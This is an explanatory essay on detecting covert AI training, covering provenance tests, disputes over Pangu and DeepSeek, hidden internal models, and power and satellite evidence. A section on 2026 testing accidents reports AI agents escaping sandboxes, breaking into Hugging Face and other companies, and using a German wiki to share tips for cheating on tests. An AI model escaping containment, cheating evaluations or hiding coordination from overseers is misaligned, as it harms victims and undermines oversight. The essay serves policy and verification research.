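Exposure seems to start with the product when it hurts people, as the milk and the ignition switches did, or when somebody measures what the company is lying about, such as exhaust fumes or the species of the meat. Insiders tend to come first when the lie is about records or working practices. That was true of Ranbaxy, and of ships whose crew members reported them for secretly dumping oily waste, which doesn't affect the cargo. Tests of the product can then support what the insiders allege, as they did with Theranos. At Volkswagen, the measurements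 came first and an employee later explained what they had shown.

Breaking a limit on training compute is more like Ranbaxy's false test dates, which couldn't be discovered by examining the drugs, than Volkswagen's excess emissions, which could be measured from the cars' exhaust. Selling the model might therefore do more to confirm a suspicion of covert training than to start one.

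## What outsiders learn from a released model, and lose when it is never sold

Any customer can query an AI model offered as an online service, and if the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough chips can run the model and inspect every number in it. Outsiders have used this access to raise awkward questions about how companies made their models, but have seldom answered them conclusively.

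Published weights are more like a Volkswagen in a rental fleet than an online service is, because a developer can't change or withdraw a copy that somebody has already downloaded. An online service runs on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can close a tester's account. It can also alter the model overnight or route some customers' questions to a different model, and the tester may not notice.

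### What a model shows about its training

Testers can measure a released model's abilities by giving it tasks, and use the results to put a rough lower bound on its training compute. If nobody knows how to make a model this good with less than a certain amount of compute, its developer probably used at least that much.

A model's abilities only loosely bound the compute used to train it, because better methods can produce the same abilities with less compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, matching Grok 4 two years after its release could take anywhere from about 7 million to 62 million H100-hours. A company with an unpublished improvement in methods could use even less.

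Published weights allow another estimate. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter in use: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. So:

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of tokens*

DeepSeek reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Anyone can check the parameter count against the published model, but they have to trust DeepSeek's report for the number of training tokens.

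Both estimates also assume that the developer started from scratch. A company that builds on another developer's model benefits from computation it never performed, so anyone enforcing a compute limit needs to know where a model came from.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, devised a test that needs only the ability to ask the models questions. It works like this:

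1. The tester chooses a suspected parent, a suspected child and a set of control models, which do similar work but are not the child's ancestors.
2. The tester draws up a few thousand short, random prompts. Predictable ones such as "To be or not to" are no use, because almost every model would continue them in the same way.
3. Every model gets the same prompts, and the tester records only the first token of each reply.
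4. The tester calculates how often the parent and child agree, as a share of all the prompts, and does the same for each control and the child.
5. For each control, a statistical test checks whether the parent's score is higher by more than luck would explain. The more controls there are, the stricter the test becomes, which keeps the overall risk of a fluke at 5% or less.
6. The tester concludes that the child descends from the parent only if the parent beats every control.

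Suppose the child agrees with the suspected parent on 1,500 of 3,000 prompts, and with the closest control on 1,200. A gap that large would occur by chance far less than once in a billion tries.

Nikolić and his co-authors ran the test on more than 600 public models. It found 80 to 90% of the true parent-child pairs, and 90 to 95% of the pairs it flagged were genuine. When the tester suspected one parent in advance, almost every match was correct. Asking more questions found more of the true pairs but also produced more false alarms, because the test began to pick up resemblances that had other causes. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four controls picked at random from a diverse collection, fewer than 10% of the matches were genuine.

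These were small models, with at most 4 billion parameters, and nobody had tried to disguise them. The 5% limit also covers only an unlucky choice of prompts, not the risk that two unrelated models give similar answers because they learned from similar data.

Tests that compare weights directly can be more accurate. Training starts from random numbers, and traces of them survive a great deal of further training. Zhang and Goldstein tested this in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025). Models that began with the same random numbers had recognisably related weights even after training on different data, whereas models that began with different numbers did not, even after training on the same data. The researchers' test made no mistakes on a benchmark of known relationships. When they tried to disguise two models by adding random noise, the noise ruined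 the models long before it hid the relationship.

Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, estimates that comparing the weights of 1,000 models of 8 billion parameters each would take about $30 of computing time. He also found several public models whose stated parents may be wrong. But his method can't detect distillation on its own, because a distilled model learns from its teacher's answers and need not share any of its weights. Tests that compare models' answers can detect distillation, but can't distinguish it from direct descent.

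### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 30 June 2025, the Chinese company Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI disputed Huawei's statement that it had trained the model from scratch, and claimed that Huawei had built it by enlarging Qwen2.5-14B, a model from its rival Alibaba.

The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), measures how widely the values are spread in four tables of weights that each layer of a model uses to relate words to one another. It then plots the spread for each table from the first layer to the last. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, where 1 would mean exactly the same shape. Most pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7, although some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9. The curves also stayed similar in a documented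 case where Alibaba enlarged one of its own models the way Huawei was supposed to have done.

Huawei denied the claim the next day. Its research division said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*. Reuters could not find out who was behind HonestAGI, and Alibaba did not immediately comment.

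Some critics argued that the spread of the weights was too crude a measure to show copying, but Zhang and Goldstein later found that the method caught 99.2% of related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of unrelated ones. Still, HonestAGI had compared all 66 pairs among twelve models, so one false match at that error rate would not be very surprising. Zhang and Goldstein themselves listed Pangu Pro as a model of unclear origin.

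Further evidence came from Huawei's published code, which contained a copyright notice naming Alibaba's Qwen team, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported in *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's Qwen*. Huawei replied that it followed open-source licences and that borrowing from open-source projects was standard practice. This is reasonable, since a company can reuse the code that runs a model without reusing the weights. An anonymous person who claimed to work at Huawei then alleged that the company had used other firms' models to catch up with its rivals, according to Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower*.

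The weights showed that the two models were unusually alike. HonestAGI also accused Huawei of fabricating parts of its technical report and suggested that the main developers probably knew, which nobody could learn from the weights. As at Volkswagen, an apparent insider came forward after an outside measurement, but this time no admission followed. When the head of the Pangu project left Huawei in March 2026, DIGITIMES reported that the departure had revived scrutiny of the affair.

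### DeepSeek's chips and copied answers

DeepSeek has faced suspicion about its chips and its training data. In its December 2024 technical report on V3, DeepSeek said the main training run took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. In June 2025, a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to large numbers of H100s, which the rules barred Chinese companies from buying. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

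If V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, each chip would have run at about a third of its rated speed for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, which is normal for a large training run. The company's account is therefore plausible, but the published model can't confirm or refute it, because the weights contain no record of which chips produced them or what other chips the company owned.

The dispute over training data began when OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on its models' answers. DeepSeek's researchers later wrote in *Nature* that they had not done so deliberately, although web pages in their training data contained some text written by OpenAI's models. In September 2026, the United States accused Chinese AI companies more generally of "distillation activities at an industrial scale", as iTnews reported in *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious'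 copying of AI technology*. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called such accusations groundless and attributed the country's progress to self-reliance, according to Xinhua's *Spokesperson dismisses accusations that Chinese AI firms "copy" U.S. technologies* (2026).

Distillation leaves a mark on a model's answers. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares two models built on the same base, one of which had learned from DeepSeek's answers. The one that had learned from them chose the same first token as DeepSeek-V3 about ten percentage points more often than the other. Across the 13 models in the comparison, though, shared training data explained most of the agreement. A resemblance alone doesn't show whether a developer collected millions of answers from a rival's model or came across them on the web. The rival's customer records are better evidence, since they show which accounts asked for what.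 When a company distils its own secret model, no outsider has such records.

### What disappears without a release

If a model never leaves the company, outsiders have no lawful way to obtain it. Anyone could rent a Volkswagen and test it, but people can use an internal model only if they work at the company or are invited. Kwon and Casper list what draws attention to a model on the market: its launch, users' reports, researchers' analysis, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny. Internal deployment does not by itself produce any of these.

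If a model is never sold, outsiders could still measure its abilities if they had access to it. Without access, they would have to infer those abilities from what the company did with the model.

Volkswagen's testers also needed a standard to compare their results with. Outsiders would still have public benchmarks and rival models for this if a model were never sold, and could use them as soon as somebody obtained a result for the unsold model.

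Only employees and outsiders chosen by the company can test an internal model, and the company can usually decide what they publish. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, could not establish whether developers test their internal models as thoroughly as the ones they release.

A regulator might still be able to compel an answer, because a law can give inspectors powers that don't depend on a sale, but it would need some reason to ask. Kwon and Casper point out that a proposed US federal law would let officials demand code, data and weights, but would help only if they already knew which company to investigate. If the company also sells other models to the public, the regulator could threaten to stop those sales, much as California threatened to stop sales of Volkswagen's 2016 cars.

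### Selling something else

A company could keep its forbidden model and sell something made with it. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum essay about companies that might hide very rapid AI progress, suggests that the company could go on charging for weaker models, give a few partners limited access, or use its best model to compete in a lucrative business such as financial trading. If anyone asked about a delayed release, it could say the model was still misbehaving in tests.

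Ordinary provenance tests would help little here because they all need access to the parent model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* compares the answers of two models, and the tests by Ritch and by Zhang and Goldstein compare two sets of weights. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that returns a list of probable parents at a chosen level of confidence, but the list can't include a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

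Even access to both models' weights might not be enough to show that one was derived from the other. Ritch tested Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta made by cutting down a larger public model, Llama-3.1-8B, and then distilling it at length. His method scores the difference between two models as an angle, and unrelated models score close to a right angle, or about 1.571 radians. This pair scored 1.565, so the two models looked unrelated.

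A model on sale could still arouse suspicion by being surprisingly good for its size. But better data or a new method could explain that too, and the company would not have to say which. The model on sale would become much more useful as evidence if an employee leaked the secret model or inspectors seized it, because inspectors could then compare the two models' answers.

This middle case may be harder to catch than a company that sells nothing, because a company with millions of customers can say its chips are serving them. A company with a large data centre and no customers is more likely to face questions about what its chips are doing.

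### Why a company might not sell its best model

The strongest commercial reason to keep a model in-house is that it can do AI research. Stix and her co-authors argue that a company able to go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions might gain far more from faster progress than from selling access. Selling access would also give competitors the same help. According to *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025), Google already has a coding assistant, trained on its private data, that only its employees can use.

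Secrecy could also protect the company's lead. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* adds that an announcement might attract foreign spies, provoke rivals to spend more, or lead the company's own government to shut down or take over the project.

Some developers might hold a model back because they think it is dangerous. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

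The main argument against secrecy is money. The forum essay's guess is that a secret burst of rapid AI progress would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, with anything from $70 million to $2 trillion plausible. Investors look closely at revenue and user numbers, and a hidden product has neither. A successful public product also makes recruiting easier, and customers' use of it may help improve the next model.

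A secret model also loses its value quickly, because competitors will soon be able to build one as good for much less. The company would have to earn its return within perhaps a year or two, from internal use alone. That seems feasible if the model speeds up research, and difficult otherwise.

The essay concludes that a secret project of this kind is "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". Selling weaker models while withholding the best one seems considerably more likely than selling nothing, because the company would keep most of its income. Selling nothing makes sense mainly for a company with very patient investors.

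Safe Superintelligence is such a company. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it with two others in 2024. They announced that it would have "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning an AI far more capable than people. Stix and her colleagues infer that it would probably keep every earlier model to itself. In November 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company had raised $3 billion. That is about six times the estimated cost of training Grok 4, so a company can raise enough for a frontier run without selling anything, at least if it has a famous founder.

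### How outsiders have learned of unreleased models

Developers routinely use models internally before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. It finished Voice Engine, a model that imitates voices, more than a year before presenting it publicly in early 2024. Outsiders know about both delays because OpenAI disclosed them. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

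Outsiders sometimes learn about unreleased models through company announcements or leaks. In summer 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that it would not release the model for months. Delaney and Acharya report that a US government employee inadvertently leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models that July.

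The Axios report went further than these examples because it described a wide gap between internal and public models. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* observed in 2025 that companies rarely had internal models much better than their public ones. By November 2026, according to Axios, both Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than any they sold, and had found them hard to control in internal tests. The public learned this from a news report about employees' fears and could not test the models to check it.

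All of these models were lawful, and the companies did little to hide that they had unreleased models. A company that had trained one illegally would not announce its competition results or publish a history of its development. Any employee who told outsiders about it would be reporting an offence, perhaps one they had taken part in, rather than describing a disagreement about when to release a product. These examples therefore make unreleased models look easier to discover than they would be if a company were trying to hide them. They also leave out any internal model that outsiders have never heard of.

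## Traces left by using a model in private

A natural reply is that no company would spend half a billion dollars on a model and then leave it on a hard drive. The company would use it, and the results might give it away. For that to happen, five things would all have to be true:

1. The use affects something outside the company.
2. Somebody notices the effect.
3. They realise that an AI model caused it.
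4. They trace the model to the company.
5. They show that it isn't a model the company has already declared.

If each of the five had a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, all five would happen about 3% of the time. The real odds depend heavily on what the company does with the model.

### Research

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased internal model. The manuscripts fell into 372 families of related results, and OpenAI had tried the model on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. So much work appearing at once would be hard to explain without a very strong model.

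The public learned of the results because OpenAI posted them online and said what had produced them. If it had kept the manuscripts to itself, the problems would have seemed unsolved. It could also have published a few results a year under its employees' names, or credited a model already on sale. Checking a proof line by line does not reveal who or what wrote it. Even after the announcement, outsiders had the proofs but not the model, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that some objected.

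The work would not have stood out inside OpenAI's data centres either. Free Press Journal reports that most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute, which is very little for a company of this size.

Mathematics is also an unusually public use of a model, because mathematicians normally want to publish what they prove. A company with a secret model would more likely use it for AI research and put the results into its own next model. Outsiders might eventually notice that the company was improving faster than its rivals, but they could attribute that to better staff or more chips.

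Important results from unreleased models can stay private for some time. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that researchers testing such models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies dated the discoveries only to "recent months" and withheld the methods. They had already told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

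The first public sign came three days before the statement, when the National Security Agency (NSA) urged a faster move to newer encryption standards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies then confirmed their models had found the flaws behind the warning. The NSA issued the warning because the companies had already informed the government, which a company hiding an illegal model would not have done.

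A company that found these weaknesses could have used them instead of announcing them. The companies have not said what the weaknesses would let an attacker do, but in general someone who can decrypt intercepted messages can read them without accessing the sender's or the recipient's computer. Britain and its allies read encrypted German messages for much of the Second World War, and the wider public did not learn of this until the 1970s. Even if the owners of the messages realised that someone else was reading them, they would still have to work out who. At least two companies found these weaknesses independently, and they warn in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research.

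### Trading

A company could also use a secret model to trade on financial markets. The closest precedent is Medallion, a fund that the American firm Renaissance Technologies started in 1988. Renaissance uses computers to find statistical patterns in prices and trade on them. In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the journalist Gregory Zuckerman estimates that between 1988 and 2018 Medallion earned an average of 66% a year before fees and 39% after.

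Those returns have been famous in the industry for decades, yet Renaissance has kept most of its methods private, and its rivals could not work out how to copy the fund from its profits alone. The usual explanation was that Renaissance employed very good mathematicians, which was true. If an AI company began to trade with similar success, people would probably explain it the same way.

Some of what outsiders know about Medallion comes from arrangements that an AI company could avoid. The fund had outside investors until 2005, and they saw its returns. A company trading only its own money would have none. Brokers and exchanges would see its orders, but they couldn't tell from an order how the trader decided to place it. US rules also require large investment managers to publish most of their American shareholdings every quarter, but a list of shares held on one day reveals little about a firm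 that buys and sells constantly.

The authorities eventually investigated Renaissance, but over tax. In 2014 a US Senate subcommittee examined how the firm had used bank contracts to reduce the tax on Medallion's profits, and in 2021 its executives agreed to pay billions of dollars to settle the dispute. The dispute was about who owned the shares and for how long, not how the fund predicted prices. A tax inspector looking at an AI company's trading profits would have just as little reason to ask which model had produced them.

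Trading could in principle pay for a secret model. Renaissance has reportedly limited its Medallion fund to about $10 billion because larger trades would move prices against it. A fund of that size earning 66% would make $6.6 billion in a year, about 13 times the estimated cost of training Grok 4. But hardly any other fund has done so well, and a company could not be confident of matching that return.

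### Cyber operations

Using a secret model to break into other people's computers is riskier for a company than other private uses, because it always affects an outsider, who may keep detailed records. Even so, the victim may not know which model was used.

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs the main public website for sharing AI models and datasets, had logs of more than 17,000 actions by an intruder. It could tell that the actions came from an autonomous AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself. But its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company did not know which model the agent ran on. It might have been a commercial model with bypassed safeguards or an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

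Investigators normally trace an attack through the servers, accounts and stolen passwords the attacker used. These can lead to whoever ran the operation, but the model may be running on chips somewhere else, and the victim sees only the commands it issued. Those commands may not be distinctive. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the operator's speed and autonomy were new in the Hugging Face attack, but its techniques were not. A security expert told Scientific American much the same, though he was struck by how the agent combined several weaknesses and kept going.

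Capable open-weight models make attribution harder because no provider has a record of what people do with them. If an ordinary criminal could have carried out an attack with a downloaded model, the attack is poor evidence that somebody has a secret model.

An attack well beyond the ability of any known model would be better evidence. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, later wrote that the agent's sophistication had made the company suspect a frontier laboratory, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. He was right, but he could not have identified which one from the attack's sophistication alone. Such evidence will also become weaker if, as OpenAI expects, many outside models, including open-source ones, soon reach comparable abilities.

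### Accidents during testing

The attack on Hugging Face was an accident. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and the models escaped an environment that was supposed to isolate them and went looking for the answers to the test. Several other developers reported accidents in 2026. Accidents matter here because a company doesn't choose when they happen, whereas it can decide not to publish a proof or attack a rival.

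| Model and date | What happened | Who noticed first | Time until the public knew whose model it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, July | Entered Hugging Face's systems | The victim | 10 days |
| OpenAI agents, from May | Used a German wiki as a message board | A moderator, who treated it as spam | Over three months |
| Three Claude models, from April | Entered three organisations' systems | Anthropic | Three to four months for the earliest |
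| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January | Entered outside systems | Anthropic | About eight months |
| Google's Gemini, May | Entered three companies' systems | Unclear, but Google knew by the end of July | About four months |
| A Meta model, date unclear | Entered another company's systems | Unclear | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos 5, date unclear | Took unauthorised actions on the internet | The UK AI Security Institute, which was testing it | Unclear |

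Hugging Face detected its intruder within days and contacted the FBI. Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI (2026) said in its first announcement, on 21 July, that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Fox Business, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July. OpenAI disputed parts of the Reuters account without saying which. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an alert on 19 July led to an investigation, and that OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Even by OpenAI's dates, Hugging Face had published its disclosure four days before OpenAI made the connection.

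Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late May one OpenAI team saw an agent going online without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on duty let the test continue. If a developer with complete records can miss such behaviour for weeks, outsiders can't count on noticing it.

The episode did reveal a model that the public might otherwise not have heard of, though. OpenAI said that an internal research model, which it had never intended to release, was mainly responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol, a less capable model, was also involved. Hugging Face could not have told from its logs that there were two models, or that one was unreleased. OpenAI worked that out from its own records.

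Outsiders got further by themselves with the German wiki. Agents taking OpenAI's tests had made thousands of edits to DseWiki, a little-used site for programmers, to share tips on cheating. Willison dates the first posts to 24 May. A moderator noticed them on 2 June and began to clean them up as spam. In late August, researchers looking for unauthorised AI activity found more than 15,000 edits. Seetharaman and Satter (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, describe how the researchers linked them to OpenAI:

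- About half of the accounts had names that suggested a connection to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher".
- Much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses.
- OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site.

Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after the story appeared. This is the best evidence that using a model can expose its developer, because the researchers identified the company without its help. But they were lucky in the clues they had. Microsoft's cloud has many other customers, so the case rested largely on the account names and the visits. None of the clues showed which model had written the posts, or whether OpenAI had declared that model.

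Volunteers who then searched for similar activity found likely traces of agents on at least 14 websites but could not link most of the traces to any company, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

Anthropic's accidents went unnoticed for longer. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the two organisations it had reached had not detected anything. One of the three models involved was an unreleased internal research model, and its intrusion into a real company's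 systems came to light only through Anthropic's own search.

That search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic came across it in August while gathering records for an outside investigation by the evaluation group METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

Google learned of Gemini's intrusions in July but did not think they required public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It reasoned that the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as real. Willison (2026) notes that Google disclosed the intrusions only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked, and presumes somebody had tipped off the newspaper. Meta announced on 5 August that its model had hacked another company and blamed a configuration error, according to Reuters' *Meta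 AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

The UK AI Security Institute's case is different because the institute was given the model to test and deliberately let it use the internet, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains. A company with an illegal model would not give it to a government tester.

Most of these accidents became public because a developer searched its records and reported what it found. None of the developers was hiding an illegal training run, and once OpenAI had admitted an accident, its competitors had less to lose by admitting theirs. A company with a covert model could do the same search and say nothing. Without the developers' announcements, the public would still know that some AI agent had attacked Hugging Face and that OpenAI's agents had probably taken over a wiki. It might also know about Gemini, if the newspaper's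 source had enough evidence. It would probably know nothing about the four Claude incidents that Anthropic found.

Accidents may still be the most promising of these traces. A company that uses a secret model heavily for months gives it many chances to do something unexpected, and even OpenAI's attempt to isolate its models failed. But the company could reduce the risk of an accident considerably by keeping the model away from the internet and from hacking tests.

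### Why an effect proves less than a product

A burst of hundreds of research results would be conspicuous, and so would an attack on an organisation that monitors its systems well, but a company can avoid both. It can use the model quietly for AI research and trading for years. These are also two of the main reasons it might not sell the model, so the most tempting private uses are among the hardest to detect.

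Even a conspicuous effect usually has several possible explanations. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 1% chance that a company has an undeclared model, then learns of an effect that is three times as likely if the company has one as if it doesn't. The odds rise from 1:99 to 3:99, or about a 3% chance.

An inspector can keep testing a product, but cannot make a past intrusion or the work behind a finished proof happen again under different conditions. Ten independent tests, each as informative as that one effect, would multiply the odds by about 59,000 and raise the chance above 99%. Real tests of the same product are never completely independent, and testing a model gives only a rough idea of the compute that went into it. But a tester can choose the next question based on the last answer, try the same question on other models, and let a sceptic repeat the work. When the West Virginia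 team wanted to rule out an explanation, it could drive the Jetta over another route.

An outside effect is more useful as a reason to demand the company's records. If the company has kept them and someone has the power to see them, they can show which model was running and when, as OpenAI's records did after the attack on Hugging Face.

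## Physical traces of training: chips, power and buildings

Training a model takes place in the physical world, even if nobody outside the company ever sees the model or any effect of its use. Scientists once used physical traces alone to discover large-scale banned production of insulating foam.

### How air measurements exposed a banned gas

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used widely in refrigerators and to make foam. It destroys ozone high in the atmosphere, and the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, ended its production worldwide by 2010. Old foam in buildings and fridges still leaks the gas, so scientists expected emissions to continue but shrink every year.

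In 2013, the amount of CFC-11 in the air began to fall more slowly than it should have. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced 'mystery emissions' of CFCs back to eastern China*, written by some of the scientists involved, describes how they found the cause. The first study, published in May 2018, concluded from measurements at remote stations that somebody was probably making the gas again and releasing thousands of tonnes of it a year. The measurements suggested that the source was in eastern Asia but could not show exactly where.

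The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, began investigating in China as soon as that study came out. EIA's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* says the group found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by foam makers. The *New York Times* also found signs of illegal production and use, but neither organization could tell how much CFC-11 was involved.

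Meanwhile, the scientists checked the records of other monitoring stations. Most, including those in Europe and North America, showed nothing odd. But stations on Jeju Island in South Korea and Hateruma Island in Japan had recorded spikes of CFC-11 whenever polluted air drifted over from nearby industrial regions, and the spikes had grown since 2013. The team worked out where the gas had come from by using weather data to simulate how it had reached the stations.

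Research published in May 2019 traced a rise in emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical mainly to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Eastern China's emissions rose from about 6,400 tonnes a year between 2008 and 2012 to about 13,400 tonnes a year between 2014 and 2017, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The increase made up 40 to 60% of the global rise. China promised to crack down on illegal production, and by 2019 the region's emissions were back to their earlier level.

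Foam containing the gas was on sale throughout, so a customer could have sent a piece to a laboratory. Instead, outsiders exposed the violation through air measurements, without testing the foam.

The method was slow, though, and depended on luck. Emissions began to rise about five years before anyone published evidence of it, and locating the main source took another year. The researchers say they would not have found the source if the factories had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south, because no station would have picked up the gas clearly enough. They could not trace the rest of the global rise to any region.

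A rise in emissions is harder to interpret when it could also have a lawful cause, as happened with a related gas, HCFC-141b. In *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*, Western, Redington and colleagues (2022) found that emissions had grown even though countries reported making less of the gas. The extra gas might have come from unreported production, or from old appliances reaching the end of their lives, which would break no rule. The regions with good enough monitoring accounted for only about 30% of the world's emissions, and the researchers could not determine where the increase came from or what caused it.

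A training run gives off a great deal of heat, but so do the same chips when they run a finished model for customers, and a forbidden run releases no chemical that would identify it. Investigators would have to look for large-scale computing and then find out what it was for.

### Electricity

The power that a large run needs follows from the power of a single server. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, use a figure of 10,200 watts for a server with eight H100s. For 100,000 chips, the sum is:

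*100,000 ÷ 8 = 12,500 servers*

*12,500 × 10.2 kilowatts = 127.5 megawatts*

That is about 130 megawatts at full load, before cooling and other overheads, for which Berg and Ho add a tenth.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that 6 megawatts is about what 5,500 American homes consume. At that rate, 130 megawatts would supply nearly 120,000 homes. An electricity company would know about a customer of that size, and a government could require it to report all such customers.

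The resulting list would be useful but long. In 2023, about 500 data centres worldwide already had a capacity above 10 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart also cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data centres' electricity was used for work other than AI. Even at a site full of AI chips, the monthly electricity bill would be much the same whether the company was training a forbidden model, training a permitted one or serving customers.

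More detailed measurements might help, because different kinds of work can make a chip's power use rise and fall in different patterns. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could rely on these patterns alone if a government was determined to deceive them. They think the method could work better if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could record the pattern each kind of work produces on those chips. A company has fewer resources for deception than a state, but it also has a strong reason to make a forbidden run look ordinary.

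### Buildings and satellite images

Satellite images can show a data centre under construction, along with the cooling equipment and electrical substations around it. Analysts can use these to estimate how much power the site could use and roughly how many chips it might hold.

Outsiders can estimate the computing capacity of a large site that they already know about. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a November 2026 estimate for a data centre that Huawei runs in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. It puts the site's AI computing capacity at roughly 105,000 H100-equivalents, which is 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Memphis. So a research group in another country could estimate the capacity of a site about large enough for a training run like Grok 4's.

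Images can also give some warning, because a developer has to put up a new building before it can train anything there. The warning may be short, since xAI built its first Colossus cluster in just over four months. Berg and Ho note that 16 months would normally be very fast for such a project.

Finding an undeclared site is harder. Cooling equipment might distinguish a building full of AI chips from an ordinary data centre, but Scher and Thiergart expect a state could hide the difference fairly easily. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger checks. Images are of little use against a company that runs its secret project in a data centre it already owns or rents, because there is no new construction to see and images don't show which program is running.

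### What happened when China banned Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining provides the closest thing to a record of hidden computing on this scale. Miners run specialised computers that make enormous numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle, and a miner who finds an answer earns new coins. China banned mining in June 2021.

Researchers followed the effects using data from mining pools, in which miners combine their guesses and share the income. The pools reported roughly where their members were. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), China's reported share of the world's mining fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22% in September. Miners could hardly have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. The centre thought it more likely that many had kept mining and disguised their location until they felt safer, in which case the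 data probably missed a good deal of mining in China during those two months.

Five years later, much of it was still there. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) puts China's share of global hashrate at 12.2% in the third quarter of 2026, behind only the United States and Russia. That is about 115 million trillion guesses a second. If the machines use around 20 joules of electricity per trillion guesses, which is typical of fairly recent models, they draw about 2.3 gigawatts in total, nearly 18 times the power of 100,000 H100s.

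Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) describes Bitcoin mining in China as partly underground and partly "semi-tolerated", so some officials presumably know about it and leave it alone. The 2.3 gigawatts of mining there therefore does not show that China searched hard for it and failed to find it. Philpot attributes a recent decline to enforcement in Xinjiang, in the far west, which suggests that the authorities do find mines when they look. But the national estimates don't show how they find them or how many they miss. According to TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025), the public data do not break China's total down by region.

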